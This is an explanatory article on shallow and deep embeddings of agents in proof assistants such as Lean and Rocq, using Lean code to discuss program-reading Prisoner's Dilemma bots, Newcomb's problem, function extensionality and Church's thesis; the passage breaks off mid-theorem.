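# Shallow and deep embeddings of agents in proof assistants

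## Two ways to write an agent in a proof assistant

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Agda or Isabelle, is a program in which people write definitions and proofs in a formal language, and which checks every step mechanically. Some researchers now use proof assistants to study agents, meaning programs that take in information and return a choice. To prove that an agent cooperates, or that a predictor can foresee what it does, they must first write the agent in the proof assistant's language. There are two standard ways to do this. In a shallow embedding, the agent is an ordinary function in that language. In a deep embedding, the agent is a piece of data, a syntax tree, and a separate definition specifies what such a tree does when it runs.

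The importance of choosing between a shallow and a deep embedding becomes clear when one agent has to read another. In October 2022, a user of an online forum about proof assistants asked how to define, in Coq, a two-player game in which each player is a program with access to its opponent's source code. The user sketched a player that takes an opponent of type `bot` as input, searches for a proof that this opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. As the user knew, the sketch did not compile because there is no type `bot`.

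The question came out of *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022), where such players are short Python functions. Each function stores a text copy of itself in a field named `source`, and the outcome of a game is the pair `(agent1(agent2.source), agent2(agent1.source))`. Python does not force the text to match the function. This is harmless on paper, where the reader can see that the two agree, but in a proof assistant the agreement would need a proof.

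### What Lean checks

The examples here use Lean 4. Four lines show most of what a reader needs:

```lean
#check (3 : Nat)                            -- a type: 3 is a natural number
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n         -- a definition
inductive Action where | C | D              -- an inductive type
theorem double_three : double 3 = 6 := rfl  -- a proved equality
```

Every expression in Lean has a type, and Lean rejects a definition whose body does not match its declared type. An inductive type is defined by a list of constructors, which are the only ways to build its values. `Action` has two constructors, `C` for "cooperate" and `D` for "defect", which take no arguments, so it has two values. A constructor can also take values of the type being defined, which allows the type to represent trees. Lean's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, describes the values of an inductive type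 as freely generated, which means that different constructors never produce the same value, and one constructor produces the same value twice only from the same arguments. Lean can therefore prove that `C` and `D` differ, and that two trees of different shape differ.

The fourth line states an equality and proves it with `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself. This is enough here because Lean can compute `double 3` and get 6. When a variable blocks the computation, the author has to supply an argument or call a tactic, a program that looks for one.

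Tactics can have bugs without putting the theorems at risk. Each tactic has to produce a complete proof term, and, as Lean's language reference explains, a small kernel that does nothing else checks that term. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) relied on this in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, where they formalized games between programs that read each other. Language models wrote most of their Lean source, but the researchers did not need to trust the proofs because the kernel checks every theorem. No kernel can check whether a definition captures what its author meant by "agent". If the definition leaves out the agent's source code, the theorems built on it will be correct but will not be about source code.

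Inductive types also explain why the forum user's `bot` does not exist. The obvious attempt is this:

```lean
inductive Bot where | mk : (Bot → Action) → Bot   -- Lean rejects this line
```

Lean and Coq both have a positivity rule, which lets the type being defined appear in a constructor's arguments as the result of a function but never as its input. Without this rule, the logic would be inconsistent. If Lean accepted `Bot`, every bot would contain a function from bots to actions. Let *f* be the function that takes a bot *b* and plays D if *b* plays C against itself, and C otherwise. A bot built from *f* would then play C against itself exactly when it plays D against itself. This is a contradiction, from which a proof assistant can prove anything.

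One reply on the forum gave the usual solution, which is to define a type of codes for bots, then a function that decodes each code into behaviour, and to let bots take codes as inputs. A function from `Code` to `Action` breaks no rule because `Code` is already defined. The contrarian function *f* can still exist as a native Lean function on codes. If every code decodes to a function that always returns an action, the old argument shows only that no code in the language decodes to *f*, which doesn't make the logic inconsistent.

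### One function, two embeddings

Doubling a number is about the smallest example that shows the difference. In a shallow embedding the program is the Lean function itself. Here are two versions of it, with a proof that they are equal:

```lean
def sumFn  (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n
def prodFn (n : Nat) : Nat := 2 * n

example : sumFn = prodFn := by
  funext n
  change n + n = 2 * n
  omega
```

The step `funext n` applies function extensionality, the principle that two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input. The last line calls a tactic for linear arithmetic. The theorem has the form `sumFn = prodFn`, which equates the functions themselves, so anything true of one is true of the other.

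A deep embedding starts with a type of expressions and an evaluator:

```lean
inductive Expr where
  | input : Expr
  | const : Nat → Expr
  | plus  : Expr → Expr → Expr
  | times : Expr → Expr → Expr

def eval : Expr → Nat → Nat
  | .input,     n => n
  | .const k,   _ => k
  | .plus a b,  n => eval a n + eval b n
  | .times a b, n => eval a n * eval b n
```

A value of type `Expr` does nothing by itself. It is a tree with labels on its nodes, and `eval` walks down the tree to work out a number. The two doubling programs become two trees:

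```lean
def sumCode  : Expr := .plus .input .input
def prodCode : Expr := .times (.const 2) .input

example : sumCode ≠ prodCode := by simp [sumCode, prodCode]

example (n : Nat) : eval sumCode n = eval prodCode n := by
  change n + n = 2 * n
  omega
```

Both theorems hold. The trees differ because one has `plus` at its root and the other has `times`, but they evaluate alike by the same arithmetic as before. A Lean function on `Expr` can now inspect how a program is written. For example, a function that checks whether a tree contains a multiplication returns false for `sumCode` and true for `prodCode`. Properties that depend on how a program is written are called intensional, while those that depend only on inputs and outputs are called extensional.

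The method is the same in Rocq. *Pleasant Imperative Program Proofs with GallinaC* (2025) describes a deep embedding as one that defines the language through data structures such as inductive types, and a shallow one as a subset of the host language. It also notes that Rocq's function language, Gallina, admits only functions that always terminate, for the sake of soundness, while a deep embedding can describe a language with endless loops. A practical advantage of shallow embedding is that the host's existing theorems and tactics apply directly to the programs, because they are host functions. The arithmetic tactic above needed no preparation for `sumFn`, whereas for `sumCode` someone first had to write a type and an evaluator.

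An author can mix the two styles in one project. Wang, Cao and Tao (2023) point out in *Verifying Programs with Logic and Extended Proof Rules* that a verification tool contains a programming language, a language for assertions about programs and a logic for proving those assertions, and that each of them can be deep or shallow. Likewise, a project can store its agents as trees and still state its theorems about them as ordinary Lean propositions. That is enough if only the human author reasons about the agents. If the agents are to search for proofs about each other, as in the forum user's sketch, the statements and proofs they handle must also be data.

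### The origin of the terms

Boulton, Gordon and colleagues (1992) named the two approaches in *Experience with embedding hardware description languages in HOL*, a report on three Cambridge projects that brought languages for describing circuits into HOL, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. A deep embedding represents the syntax of circuit descriptions as terms of the logic and defines, inside the logic, functions that assign meanings to them. A shallow embedding puts only the meanings into the logic and leaves the user interface to translate program text into them. They distinguished the two by whether the syntax is represented by a type in HOL or by a type in ML, the programming language around HOL.

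Of the three languages, ELLA and Silage got shallow embeddings and VHDL got a deep one. ELLA was large, and a shallow embedding saved the team from having to define its syntax inside the logic. VHDL's informal definition explains what a program means by describing how a simulator runs it, so the team set out to model the simulator. A simulator is an interpreter that works on program texts, so a model of it has to include those texts. Likewise, a model of an agent that reads source code has to include source code.

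Boulton and colleagues also describe a trade-off that still holds. A deep embedding lets one prove theorems about whole classes of programs, because a variable can range over syntax trees. A shallow embedding takes less setup, but it has no variables for programs, and the translation from text to meaning happens outside the logic, where no proof covers it. If the programs are native Lean functions, a theorem can still begin "for every function from numbers to numbers", but this includes functions that no program computes, and the theorem cannot be restricted to, for example, programs with fewer than a hundred nodes.

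Programmers used shallow embedding before it had that name. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of software verification, traces it to the early 1960s and Lisp, whose macros let programmers build small languages out of Lisp itself. Logics can be embedded as well as programs. In *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (2025), Benzmüller wrote the same modal logic (a logic of necessity and possibility) in both styles in Isabelle/HOL. In the deep version, a formula is a value of a datatype. In the leanest shallow version, it is a function that takes a possible world and returns true or false, so the formula's syntactic structure is lost.

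### Gödel codes

Syntax can also be represented by numbers instead of trees. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel assigned a natural number, now called a Gödel code, to every formula and every proof, so that he could express claims about them in arithmetic, whose statements concern only numbers. Any scheme works if it gives different objects different codes and allows an object's parts to be recovered from its code. For the toy language, one could give `input` the code 1, `const k` the code 2 · 3ᵏ, `plus a b` the code 4 · 3ᵃ · 5ᵇ and `times a b` the code 8 · 3ᵃ · 5ᵇ, where the exponents *a* and *b* are the codes of the two subtrees. The exponent of 2 in a code's factorization identifies the constructor, and the exponents of 3 and 5 give its arguments. `sumCode` then has the code 4 · 3 · 5 = 60. The code of `const 2` is 18, so `prodCode`, which evaluates to the same results as `sumCode`, has the code 8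 · 3¹⁸ · 5 = 15,496,819,560.

Statements about programs turn into statements about numbers in the same way. For example, "this tree has a multiplication at its root" becomes "8 divides this number". Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety* that, with more work, one can write an arithmetical sentence which means that some number encodes a valid proof of a given statement. The proof system that Duclaux and colleagues built in Lean depends on this, since its sentences can mention only numbers and two constants for the actions. A tree and its Gödel code carry the same information, and both count as deep embeddings. Trees are far easier to work with, and Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, provides a type of trees for programs and a numbering of them.

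### The predictor and CliqueBot

Two situations serve as test cases. In the first, a predictor must predict an agent's choice. The best-known version is Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that holds a thousand dollars. The predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. In Lean, the predictor is a function that takes an agent and returns a choice. It is one example of an inspector, a function that takes an agent and returns an answer about it. The predictor can apply a native function agent to an input and look at the result. If the agent is a code, the predictor can run the evaluator on it and also read the tree.

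The second case is the forum user's game, a Prisoner's Dilemma played once between two programs. Each program returns C (cooperate) or D (defect). If both cooperate, each gets R. If both defect, each gets P. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S, with T > R > P > S (for example, 3, 2, 1 and 0). Whatever the other does, a player gets more by defecting, so two players who know nothing of each other both defect and get P. The game changes when each program receives the other's source code before it chooses, because each is then both an agent and an inspector of the other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that this exchange makes the game analogous to Newcomb's problem.

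The simplest program that profits from the exchange cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz each described a version of it, and Barasz and colleagues named it CliqueBot. Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate and get R each. A player who submits any other program instead meets a defecting CliqueBot and gets P at best, which is less than R, so neither side gains by switching. Given a syntax type `Code` on which Lean can decide equality, the rule takes one line:

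```lean
def cliqueBot (me opp : Code) : Action := if opp = me then .C else .D
```

In this version, each player receives its own code and its opponent's. A program that receives only its opponent's code has to contain a description of itself, which is possible through a technique called quining.

In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), which calls the program IsMeBot, CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself that differs by a single comment. Levine calls it "a poor citizen" because it defects against agents that behave just as it does but are written in another format or programming language. Two CliqueBots that used different Gödel numberings would also defect against each other. This is a serious fault for real cooperation, and much of the later work on such games is a search for programs without it. But it makes CliqueBot useful for studying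 encodings, because its choice depends only on how its opponent is written. Replacing `n + n` with `2 * n` in one of two identical copies ends their cooperation. If the players were native functions instead of codes, the test `opp = me` would still make sense, but by function extensionality it would compare only what the two functions return.

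## Why a native function hides its source code

In Lean, function extensionality is a theorem named `funext`. For functions on the natural numbers it comes to this:

```lean
example (f g : Nat → Nat) (h : ∀ n, f n = g n) : f = g := funext h
```

The symbol `∀` means "for every", so `h` is a proof that `f` and `g` agree on every input, and `funext h` turns it into a proof that they are equal. Whether this should hold depends on what we mean by a function. Lean's textbook contrasts two views. On the extensional view, which is standard in set theory, a function is just its table of inputs and outputs. On the intensional view, it is an algorithm, and two algorithms can be different functions even if they always give the same output. Agents that read source code need the intensional view, but Lean's logic imposes the extensional one because of a feature that Lean has for different reasons.

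### How Lean proves funext

Lean's documentation, in a passage in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive, explains that many systems related to Lean cannot prove function extensionality from their core logic, so users who want it add it as an axiom. Lean can prove function extensionality because it has quotient types. A quotient type starts from an existing type and a relation on it, and makes related values equal. For example, if two numbers are related when they leave the same remainder on division by 7, then 4 and 11 become the same value.

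The construction has a few built-in parts. `Quot r` is the quotient of a type by the relation `r`, and `Quot.mk r a` is the value of that quotient which comes from `a`. `Quot.lift` turns a function on the original type into a function on the quotient, provided the author proves that it gives related values the same result. The axiom `Quot.sound` makes `Quot.mk r a` and `Quot.mk r b` equal whenever `a` and `b` are related. To prove `funext`, Lean's library applies all this to functions, with "same outputs" as the relation. Restricted to functions on numbers, the proof looks like this:

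```lean
def SameOutputs (f g : Nat → Nat) : Prop := ∀ n, f n = g n

def applyQ (q : Quot SameOutputs) (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  Quot.liftOn q (fun f => f n) (fun _ _ h => h n)

theorem agree_eq (f g : Nat → Nat) (h : ∀ n, f n = g n) : f = g := by
  have e : Quot.mk SameOutputs f = Quot.mk SameOutputs g := Quot.sound h
  change applyQ (Quot.mk SameOutputs f) = applyQ (Quot.mk SameOutputs g)
  rw [e]
```

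The function `applyQ` applies a value of the quotient to a number, using `Quot.liftOn`, which is `Quot.lift` with its arguments in another order. It is well defined because related functions return the same output on `n`. The `have` line uses the axiom to show that `f` and `g`, which are related, have equal images in the quotient. The `change` line replaces the goal `f = g` with a statement about those images. Lean accepts the replacement because it has a rule for computing `Quot.lift` on a value made by `Quot.mk`. By that rule, `applyQ (Quot.mk SameOutputs f)` computes to the function that sends `n` to `f n`, which is `f`. The last line substitutes one image for the other, using their equality.

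According to Lean's reference manual, the computation rule is essential here. An ordinary equation with the same content would not be enough, because the expression to be rewritten is inside a function body, where rewriting by an equation already requires function extensionality.

`funext` depends on a single axiom, `Quot.sound`, which Lean also uses for constructions such as finite sets. An author could avoid calling `funext` but could not make it false, and avoiding it is awkward in practice. According to Wieser's *Chaining extensionality lemmas in Lean's Mathlib*, the common tactic `ext` finds and applies theorems of this kind, reducing an equation between functions to an equation at every input.

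### Equal outputs, equal answers

If two agents agree on every input, they are equal by `funext`, so every inspector returns the same answer for both.

```lean
theorem inspector_lemma {β : Type} (P : (Nat → Nat) → β)
    (f g : Nat → Nat) (h : ∀ n, f n = g n) : P f = P g := by
  rw [funext h]
```

The lemma assumes nothing about `P`, so it covers an inspector that runs the agent on a thousand inputs as well as one that no computer could run, such as an inspector that returns true exactly if the agent outputs 0 on some input. A native inspector can therefore depend on the whole infinite table of the agent's inputs and outputs, which is far more than someone querying a black box could learn, but it cannot depend on anything else. According to the manual, "nothing in Lean's logic can observe any difference between two equal terms".

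Suppose a native version of the test for multiplications, `usesTimes`, returned false for `sumFn` and true for `prodFn`, the two doubling functions from the previous section. The two functions agree on every input, so the lemma would imply false = true. For the same reason, no native function can return the tree `sumCode` when given `sumFn` and `prodCode` when given `prodFn`. Some type theories do have such an operation, called quotation, but they give up function extensionality to have it.

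Rocq's native functions are as closed to inspectors as Lean's, even without function extensionality. Plain Rocq neither proves nor refutes that principle. If someone could define an inspector in plain Rocq and prove that it gave different answers for two functions with equal outputs, that would refute the principle, so nobody can do this.

Lean stores the definition of a native function, prints it on request and uses it to compute. In the textbook's example, `f x = x` and `g x = 0 + x`. One can prove `f = g` with `funext`, but `rfl` does not prove it, because Lean computes addition by recursion on the second argument, which here is a variable. The software therefore treats the two definitions differently, but no theorem about `f` and `g` can express the difference, because it would have to be true of one and false of the other, which is impossible when they are equal.

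### CliqueBot without its code

CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own. To see what remains of it as a native function, let an agent be a function from numbers to actions, where the number might be a message that both players receive. The rule gets its own function as `me` and the opponent's as `opp`:

```lean
open Classical in
noncomputable def cliqueFn (me opp : Nat → Action) : Action :=
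  if opp = me then .C else .D

theorem clique_rewrite (me opp : Nat → Action)
    (h : ∀ n, opp n = me n) : cliqueFn me opp = .C := by
  unfold cliqueFn
  exact if_pos (funext h)
```

An `if` in Lean needs a method for deciding its condition. Lean can compare two syntax trees node by node, but two functions on the natural numbers have infinitely many outputs, and no general algorithm can decide whether they are equal. `open Classical` supplies a substitute based on Lean's axiom of choice, which produces a value from just a proof that one exists. Lean then accepts the definition only if it is marked `noncomputable`, and generates no executable code for it. The textbook adds that the law of excluded middle, on which such case distinctions rest, follows from choice, propositional extensionality (equivalent statements are equal) and function extensionality. The equality test therefore already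 depends on function extensionality, the principle that erases source code.

The theorem `clique_rewrite` shows that this CliqueBot cooperates with every rewriting of itself that has the same outputs, even if the other version adds a comment, multiplies instead of adding, or takes a billion extra steps. It defects against any agent whose output differs from its own for even one input number, including a number that never comes up in play.

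`cliqueFn` is arguably better at cooperating than CliqueBot. Levine complained that CliqueBot defects against agents that behave just as it does but are written differently, and `cliqueFn` doesn't do this. But it is wrong as a formalization of CliqueBot, because CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself with one added comment and `cliqueFn` provably does not. If there were finitely many possible inputs, Lean could compare the two functions' input-output tables without classical logic, but the test would still compare behaviour.

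### Agents that take agents as input

In the actual game, the agent's input is its opponent, not a number. This requires a type `Agent` whose values are essentially functions from `Agent` to `Action`, which creates a second obstacle for native functions, separate from `funext`. The previous section's `Bot`, whose constructor is `mk : (Bot → Action) → Bot`, breaks the positivity rule, and Lean's kernel rejects it for "a non positive occurrence of the datatypes being declared". According to Lean's *Inductive Types*, the rule applies no matter how many more function types surround the occurrence.

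If Lean accepted the type anyway, the contradiction described earlier would follow, from a bot that does the opposite of what each opponent does against itself. That argument does not depend on how the type came about, and Lean can check it for any type at all:

```lean
def swap : Action → Action
  | .C => .D
  | .D => .C

theorem swap_ne (a : Action) : swap a ≠ a := by cases a <;> simp [swap]

theorem no_agent_type (Agent : Type) (play : Agent → Agent → Action)
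    (build : (Agent → Action) → Agent)
    (h : ∀ s, play (build s) = s) : False := by
  have e := congrFun (h fun a => swap (play a a))
    (build fun a => swap (play a a))
  exact swap_ne _ e.symm
```

Here `swap` exchanges C and D, `build` makes an agent from a strategy, and `h` is the assumption that the agent plays that strategy. The conclusion is `False`, so no type can contain an agent for every function from agents to actions. The proof is Georg Cantor's diagonal argument that a set always has more subsets than elements. Rocq also has a positivity condition, which users can disable, but disabling it to define `Bot` would make the system inconsistent.

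People also run into the rule in ordinary programming. Sørby (2021) got the error while translating Rust code in which a circuit has a method that takes the circuit itself as an argument, just as an agent that reads itself takes itself as an argument.

Giving the agent its opponent's strategy in place of the opponent does not get around the rule. The constructor's argument then has the type `(Agent → Action) → Action`, in which `Agent` stands to the left of two arrows. Inoue (2025) tried a type of this form, with numbers for actions, in *positive vs strictly positive occurrence*. Lean rejected it, and Inoue objected that two negative positions ought to make a positive one. According to Lean's documentation, the rule excludes some harmless definitions, but the native CliqueBot shows that this one isn't harmless with classical logic. For each strategy `p`, take the agent that cooperates exactly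 when the strategy it receives equals `p`. Different strategies yield different agents, so the type would contain a copy of every function from agents to actions, which `no_agent_type` rules out.

A tower of types is consistent, and Lean accepts it. An agent at level 0 is an action, and an agent at level *n* + 1 is a function from agents of level *n* to actions. An agent can respond to everything that an agent one level below does, but it never meets a copy of itself. The test `opp = me` does not type-check, because `opp` and `me` have different types.

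In the Proof Assistants Stack Exchange thread (2022) where a user asked for such a game, the second answer avoids the obstacle by giving bots data as input. Each bot is a native Lean function that takes two declarations, its own and its opponent's. Declarations are the data structures in which Lean stores definitions. The function that runs the game takes the two bots and the two declarations as four separate arguments. The types don't ensure that a declaration belongs to the bot it accompanies, so someone could submit a defector with a cooperator's declaration. Similarly, nothing ensures that the `source` field of Critch and colleagues' Python players matches the function.

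### Length, running time and proofs about the opponent

The inspector lemma also rules out every other measure of how an agent is written. No native function returns the length of an agent's program, since `n + n` and `n + n + 0` differ in length but define equal functions. Likewise, none returns the running time. The length of the shortest program that computes the function can still be defined, since it depends only on behaviour, but this requires first defining a type of programs.

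Some results about these games depend on program length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* studies agents that cooperate if they find a proof that the opponent cooperates with them. The search stops at *k* + *G*(length of the opponent's program) symbols, where *k* is a parameter of the agent and *G* is an increasing function. The limit grows with the length of the opponent's program because a proof about a program has to mention it, so proofs about long programs tend to be long. The paper proves that two such agents cooperate once their parameters are large enough, provided *G* grows fast enough and the proof system encodes formulas efficiently. If the agents were native functions, their source code would be hidden, so one could not state the condition on program length or prove the theorem.

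Duclaux and colleagues work with a program of this kind, DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"). It searches all proofs of at most *k* symbols for one that its opponent cooperates with it, cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The way an opponent is written can matter to DupocBot, even when it doesn't change what the opponent does. CooperateBot cooperates immediately. A second program, call it the worrier, first searches all proofs of at most *m* symbols for one that 0 = 1, defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. The proof system is sound, so the search always fails and the worrier always cooperates, which makes it equal to CooperateBot as a native function.

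With a moderate budget *k*, DupocBot proves that CooperateBot cooperates and so cooperates with it. To prove the same about the worrier, it must prove that no proof of up to *m* symbols ends in 0 = 1. Duclaux and colleagues cite a lower bound by Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák, which shows that such a proof takes at least *m*^ε symbols for some fixed ε > 0. If *m* is large enough compared with *k*, the proof exceeds the budget, and DupocBot defects against a program that would have cooperated. By the inspector lemma, no native function on agents can treat CooperateBot and the worrier differently.

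Replacing "provable" with "true" would make a native agent cooperate exactly when its opponent cooperates with it. This rule doesn't determine what two copies do, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy it. A proof search does determine the outcome, and two copies of DupocBot cooperate if their budget is large enough. But the search needs statements and proofs as data, and the statements must refer to the opponent's source code.

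### Newcomb's problem as a native function

These losses matter only where something in the problem responds to how the agent is written. In Newcomb's problem nothing has to. The predictor can find out what the agent will do by applying it:

```lean
inductive Choice where | oneBox | twoBox

def payoff (prediction choice : Choice) : Nat :=
  match prediction, choice with
  | .oneBox, .oneBox => 1000000
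  | .oneBox, .twoBox => 1001000
  | .twoBox, .oneBox => 0
  | .twoBox, .twoBox => 1000

def newcomb (agent : Unit → Choice) : Nat :=
  payoff (agent ()) (agent ())

example : newcomb (fun _ => .oneBox) = 1000000 := rfl
example : newcomb (fun _ => .twoBox) = 1000 := rfl
```

`Unit` is a type with a single value, written `()`, so the agent faces one situation and makes one choice. The first `agent ()` in `newcomb` is the prediction and the second is the choice. A Lean function always returns the same output for the same input, so the two match, and the payoffs of 1,001,000 and 0 never occur. They would occur if one changed the agent's output while holding the prediction fixed. An agent that takes only the closed box gets 1,000,000 dollars, and one that takes both gets 1,000.

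*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes the link between prediction and choice in much the same way. It compares the agent and the predictor's model of it to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 although neither affects the other. The predictor in the paper is right only 99% of the time. A native function can express this too, by taking a weighted average of `payoff` over a right and a wrong prediction. The expected payoff is then 990,000 dollars for one box and 11,000 for two.

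Other dilemmas in the same work also need only a native function. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees whether the million is there before choosing. The agent is modelled as a function from what it sees to a choice, and the predictor applies that function to the sight of a full box. In one of the blackmail problems, a predictor sends a homeowner a letter about a rumour of termites only if either the rumour is false and the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter, or the rumour is true and the homeowner won't pay. Besides the truth of the rumour, the predictor needs only the homeowner's response to the letter, which a native function supplies. Formalising such problems with a syntax type and an evaluator would take more work without adding content.

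### Fair problems

Causal decision theorists hold that an agent should weigh only what its act causes, so they recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Some complain that the problem simply rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares respond by informally defining a problem as fair if the agent has no false beliefs and what it receives "depends only on the agent's behavior in the dilemma at hand". A predictor who scanned the agent's brain and punished it for following causal decision theory would be unfair, but Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent will do.

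A shallow embedding can express roughly those problems whose payoffs don't depend on how an agent reasons. For agents with a single possible input, this description is exact with respect to outcomes. If `P` is any native function that assigns payoffs to such agents, `P agent` depends only on the value of `agent ()`, because two agents with the same value there are equal. Writing the problem as a native function therefore amounts to a proof that it does not penalize an agent for how it reasons. If agents are represented by their source code, whoever writes the problem has to prove this separately.

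Once agents have more inputs, a problem can depend only on their behaviour and still seem unfair. If an agent's input is a description of the dilemma it faces, a native function can pay a million dollars to exactly those agents who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, whatever they do in the dilemma they actually face. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a mind reader who does this as an example of unfairness, since the reward is for conduct in a different dilemma. Their footnote raises a harder case, in which someone owns a copy of one agent, Fiona, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while others may win. The outcome depends only on behaviour in the dilemma at hand, and a native function can express it in one line, yet the problem seems unfair to Fiona. Depending only on behaviour is therefore at best part of what fairness means, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave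 open how to repair the definition.

CliqueBot and DupocBot read their opponents' code, so their choices depend on more than what their opponents do. By the standard of *Functional Decision Theory*, a game against either of them is presumably unfair, but someone who studies how programs can cooperate by reading each other still has to model it. Even if a theorist treats code-reading opponents as a special case and Newcomb's problem as the central one, real access to another agent comes in degrees. Duclaux and colleagues observe that in practice a player may be able to query a deployed AI model only as a black box, without seeing its weights. A native function suits that situation well, but not one in which the weights are open.

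Newcomb's problem falls outside the class once the predictor has limited time. Suppose the predictor runs the agent for at most a million steps and leaves the closed box empty if it has no answer by then. One agent immediately decides to take only the closed box. Another reaches the same decision after two million steps. The first gets 1,000,000 dollars and the second gets nothing. They are equal as native functions, so `newcomb`, and any other native function, must give them the same payoff. A uniform rate like the 99% above does not capture this, because the predictor is wrong only about slow agents.

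Yudkowsky and Soares write that their predictor does not care how or why an agent takes one box, "so long as you one-box predictably". A predictor with unlimited resources can predict every deterministic agent, so the word "predictably" adds no further requirement for such agents. If the predictor's resources are limited, whether it can predict an agent depends on how long the agent's program runs and how hard the program is to analyse. Two programs that always make the same choice can differ in both respects.

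## Type theories in which a function's code can be read

Function extensionality is a theorem of Lean, but not of every type theory, the kind of formal system behind Lean and similar proof assistants. Intensional Martin-Löf type theory, the basis of Agda and, with many additions, of Rocq and Lean, neither proves nor refutes it. So nobody can define an inspector of source code in that theory, just as in plain Rocq, but adding one as a new primitive creates no contradiction. This addition is a strong form of an axiom called Church's thesis, and it conflicts with principles that Lean's users rely on every day.

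### Two forms of Church's thesis

Church's thesis is the axiom that every function from natural numbers to natural numbers has a code, a program that computes it. The axiom is a formula in a theory and describes that theory's own functions. Yamada (2020), in *Game semantics of Martin-Löf type theory, part III*, warns against confusing it with the Church–Turing thesis, which equates the informal notion of computability with a formal one.

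To state it, Forster (2020), in *Church's thesis and related axioms in Coq's type theory*, assumes a function that runs programs. In Lean it could have the type `run : Nat → Nat → Nat → Option Nat`. The value of `run c x k` is `some y` if program number `c`, given the input `x`, returns `y` within `k` steps, and `none` if the program is still running. The number `k` is fuel, a bound on the evaluator's work, so `run` itself always terminates even when the program does not. The axiom then has two forms:

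```lean
-- existence:  ∀ f, ∃ c, ∀ x, ∃ k, run c x k = some (f x)
-- quotation:  a function q : (Nat → Nat) → Nat such that
--             ∀ f x, ∃ k, run (q f) x k = some (f x)
```

In the existence form, every function has a code. The quotation form supplies a function `q` that returns a code for each function. An inspector needs the quotation form, because `q` turns a native function into text. Type theory distinguishes the two forms because a proof that something exists does not in general let a program obtain it, though in everyday mathematics people move between them without noticing. Knapp (2020), in *Partial Functions and Recursion in Univalent Type Theory*, describes the difference as one between computability as a property of a function and computability as structure that comes with it.

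### Why quotation contradicts function extensionality

If a theory has both `q` and function extensionality, then `q`, like any other inspector, gives the same code to functions with the same outputs. Conversely, if `q f = q g`, then a single code computes both `f` and `g`, so their outputs agree. One can therefore decide whether `f` returns 0 on all of its infinitely many inputs by comparing two numbers, `q f` and the code `q` gives to the function that always returns 0.

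It also decides the halting problem. For a program number *c*, take the function that sends *k* to 1 if program *c* halts on its own number within *k* steps, and to 0 otherwise. Each value takes a bounded amount of work to compute. The function is constantly 0 exactly if the program never halts on its own number, and `q` can be used to check this. This contradicts Alan Turing's proof that no program decides halting, because the quotation form gives every native function a code, including this decider. Without the quotation form there would be no contradiction, since a native function might do something that no program can do. Knapp attributes the argument to Anne Troelstra.

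A small change makes the proof self-contained. Instead of asking whether a program halts on its own number, ask whether it returns 0 there:

```lean
variable (run : Nat → Nat → Nat → Option Nat) (q : (Nat → Nat) → Nat)

def signal (c k : Nat) : Nat := if run c c k = some 0 then 1 else 0

def decider (c : Nat) : Nat :=
  if q (signal run c) = q (fun _ => 0) then 0 else 1

theorem no_quotation
    (det : ∀ c x j k a b, run c x j = some a → run c x k = some b → a = b)
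    (hq : ∀ f x, ∃ k, run (q f) x k = some (f x)) : False := by
  obtain ⟨d, hd⟩ : ∃ d, d = q (decider run q) := ⟨_, rfl⟩
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hq (decider run q) d
  rw [← hd] at hk
  by_cases h : q (signal run d) = q (fun _ => 0)
  · have h0 : decider run q d = 0 := by simp [decider, h]
    rw [h0] at hk
    have h1 : signal run d k = 1 := by simp [signal, hk]
    obtain ⟨i, hi⟩ := hq (signal run d) k
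    obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := hq (fun _ => 0) k
    rw [h, h1] at hi
    have e : (1 : Nat) = 0 := det _ _ _ _ _ _ hi hj
    omega
  · have h1 : decider run q d = 1 := by simp [decider, h]
    rw [h1] at hk
    have same : ∀ j, signal run d j = 0 := by
      intro j
      unfold signal
      exact if_neg fun hj => by
        have e : (0 : Nat) = 1 := det _ _ _ _ _ _ hj hk
        omega
    exact h (congrArg q (funext same))
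```

The `variable` line makes `run` and `q` inputs to everything below it. The decider returns 0 on *c* if program *c* never returns 0 on its own number, and 1 otherwise. Let *d* be the code that `q` assigns to the decider. If the decider returns 0 on *d*, then program *d* returns 0 on its own number, so the decider should have returned 1. If the decider returns 1 on *d*, then program *d* returns 1 and never 0 on its own number, so the decider should have returned 0.

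The proof uses `funext` once, in its last line. Its only assumption about `run` is `det`, that a program never returns two different values on the same input. The proof therefore still rules out `q` for a more powerful programming language, even one whose programs could consult an oracle for the halting problem.

### When a code merely exists

The proof does not work with only the existence form, because the decider compares the codes of two functions and the existence form does not single out a code for either. Rocq lets a program extract a number from an existence proof if the program can test each candidate in turn. That method does not apply here, because testing whether a code computes `f` would mean checking infinitely many inputs.

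The existence form can therefore hold alongside function extensionality. Forster reports that Andrew Swan and Taichi Uemura proved it consistent with univalent type theory, in which function extensionality is a theorem. Forster expects the proof to carry over to Coq. Such a theory still does not let agents read each other's code, because the inspector lemma applies and knowing that the opponent's code exists does not give a player the code itself.

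In Lean even the existence form is false. Lean's axiom of choice turns the bare existence of codes into a function that picks them, and `no_quotation` does the rest:

```lean
theorem no_church
    (det : ∀ c x j k a b, run c x j = some a → run c x k = some b → a = b)
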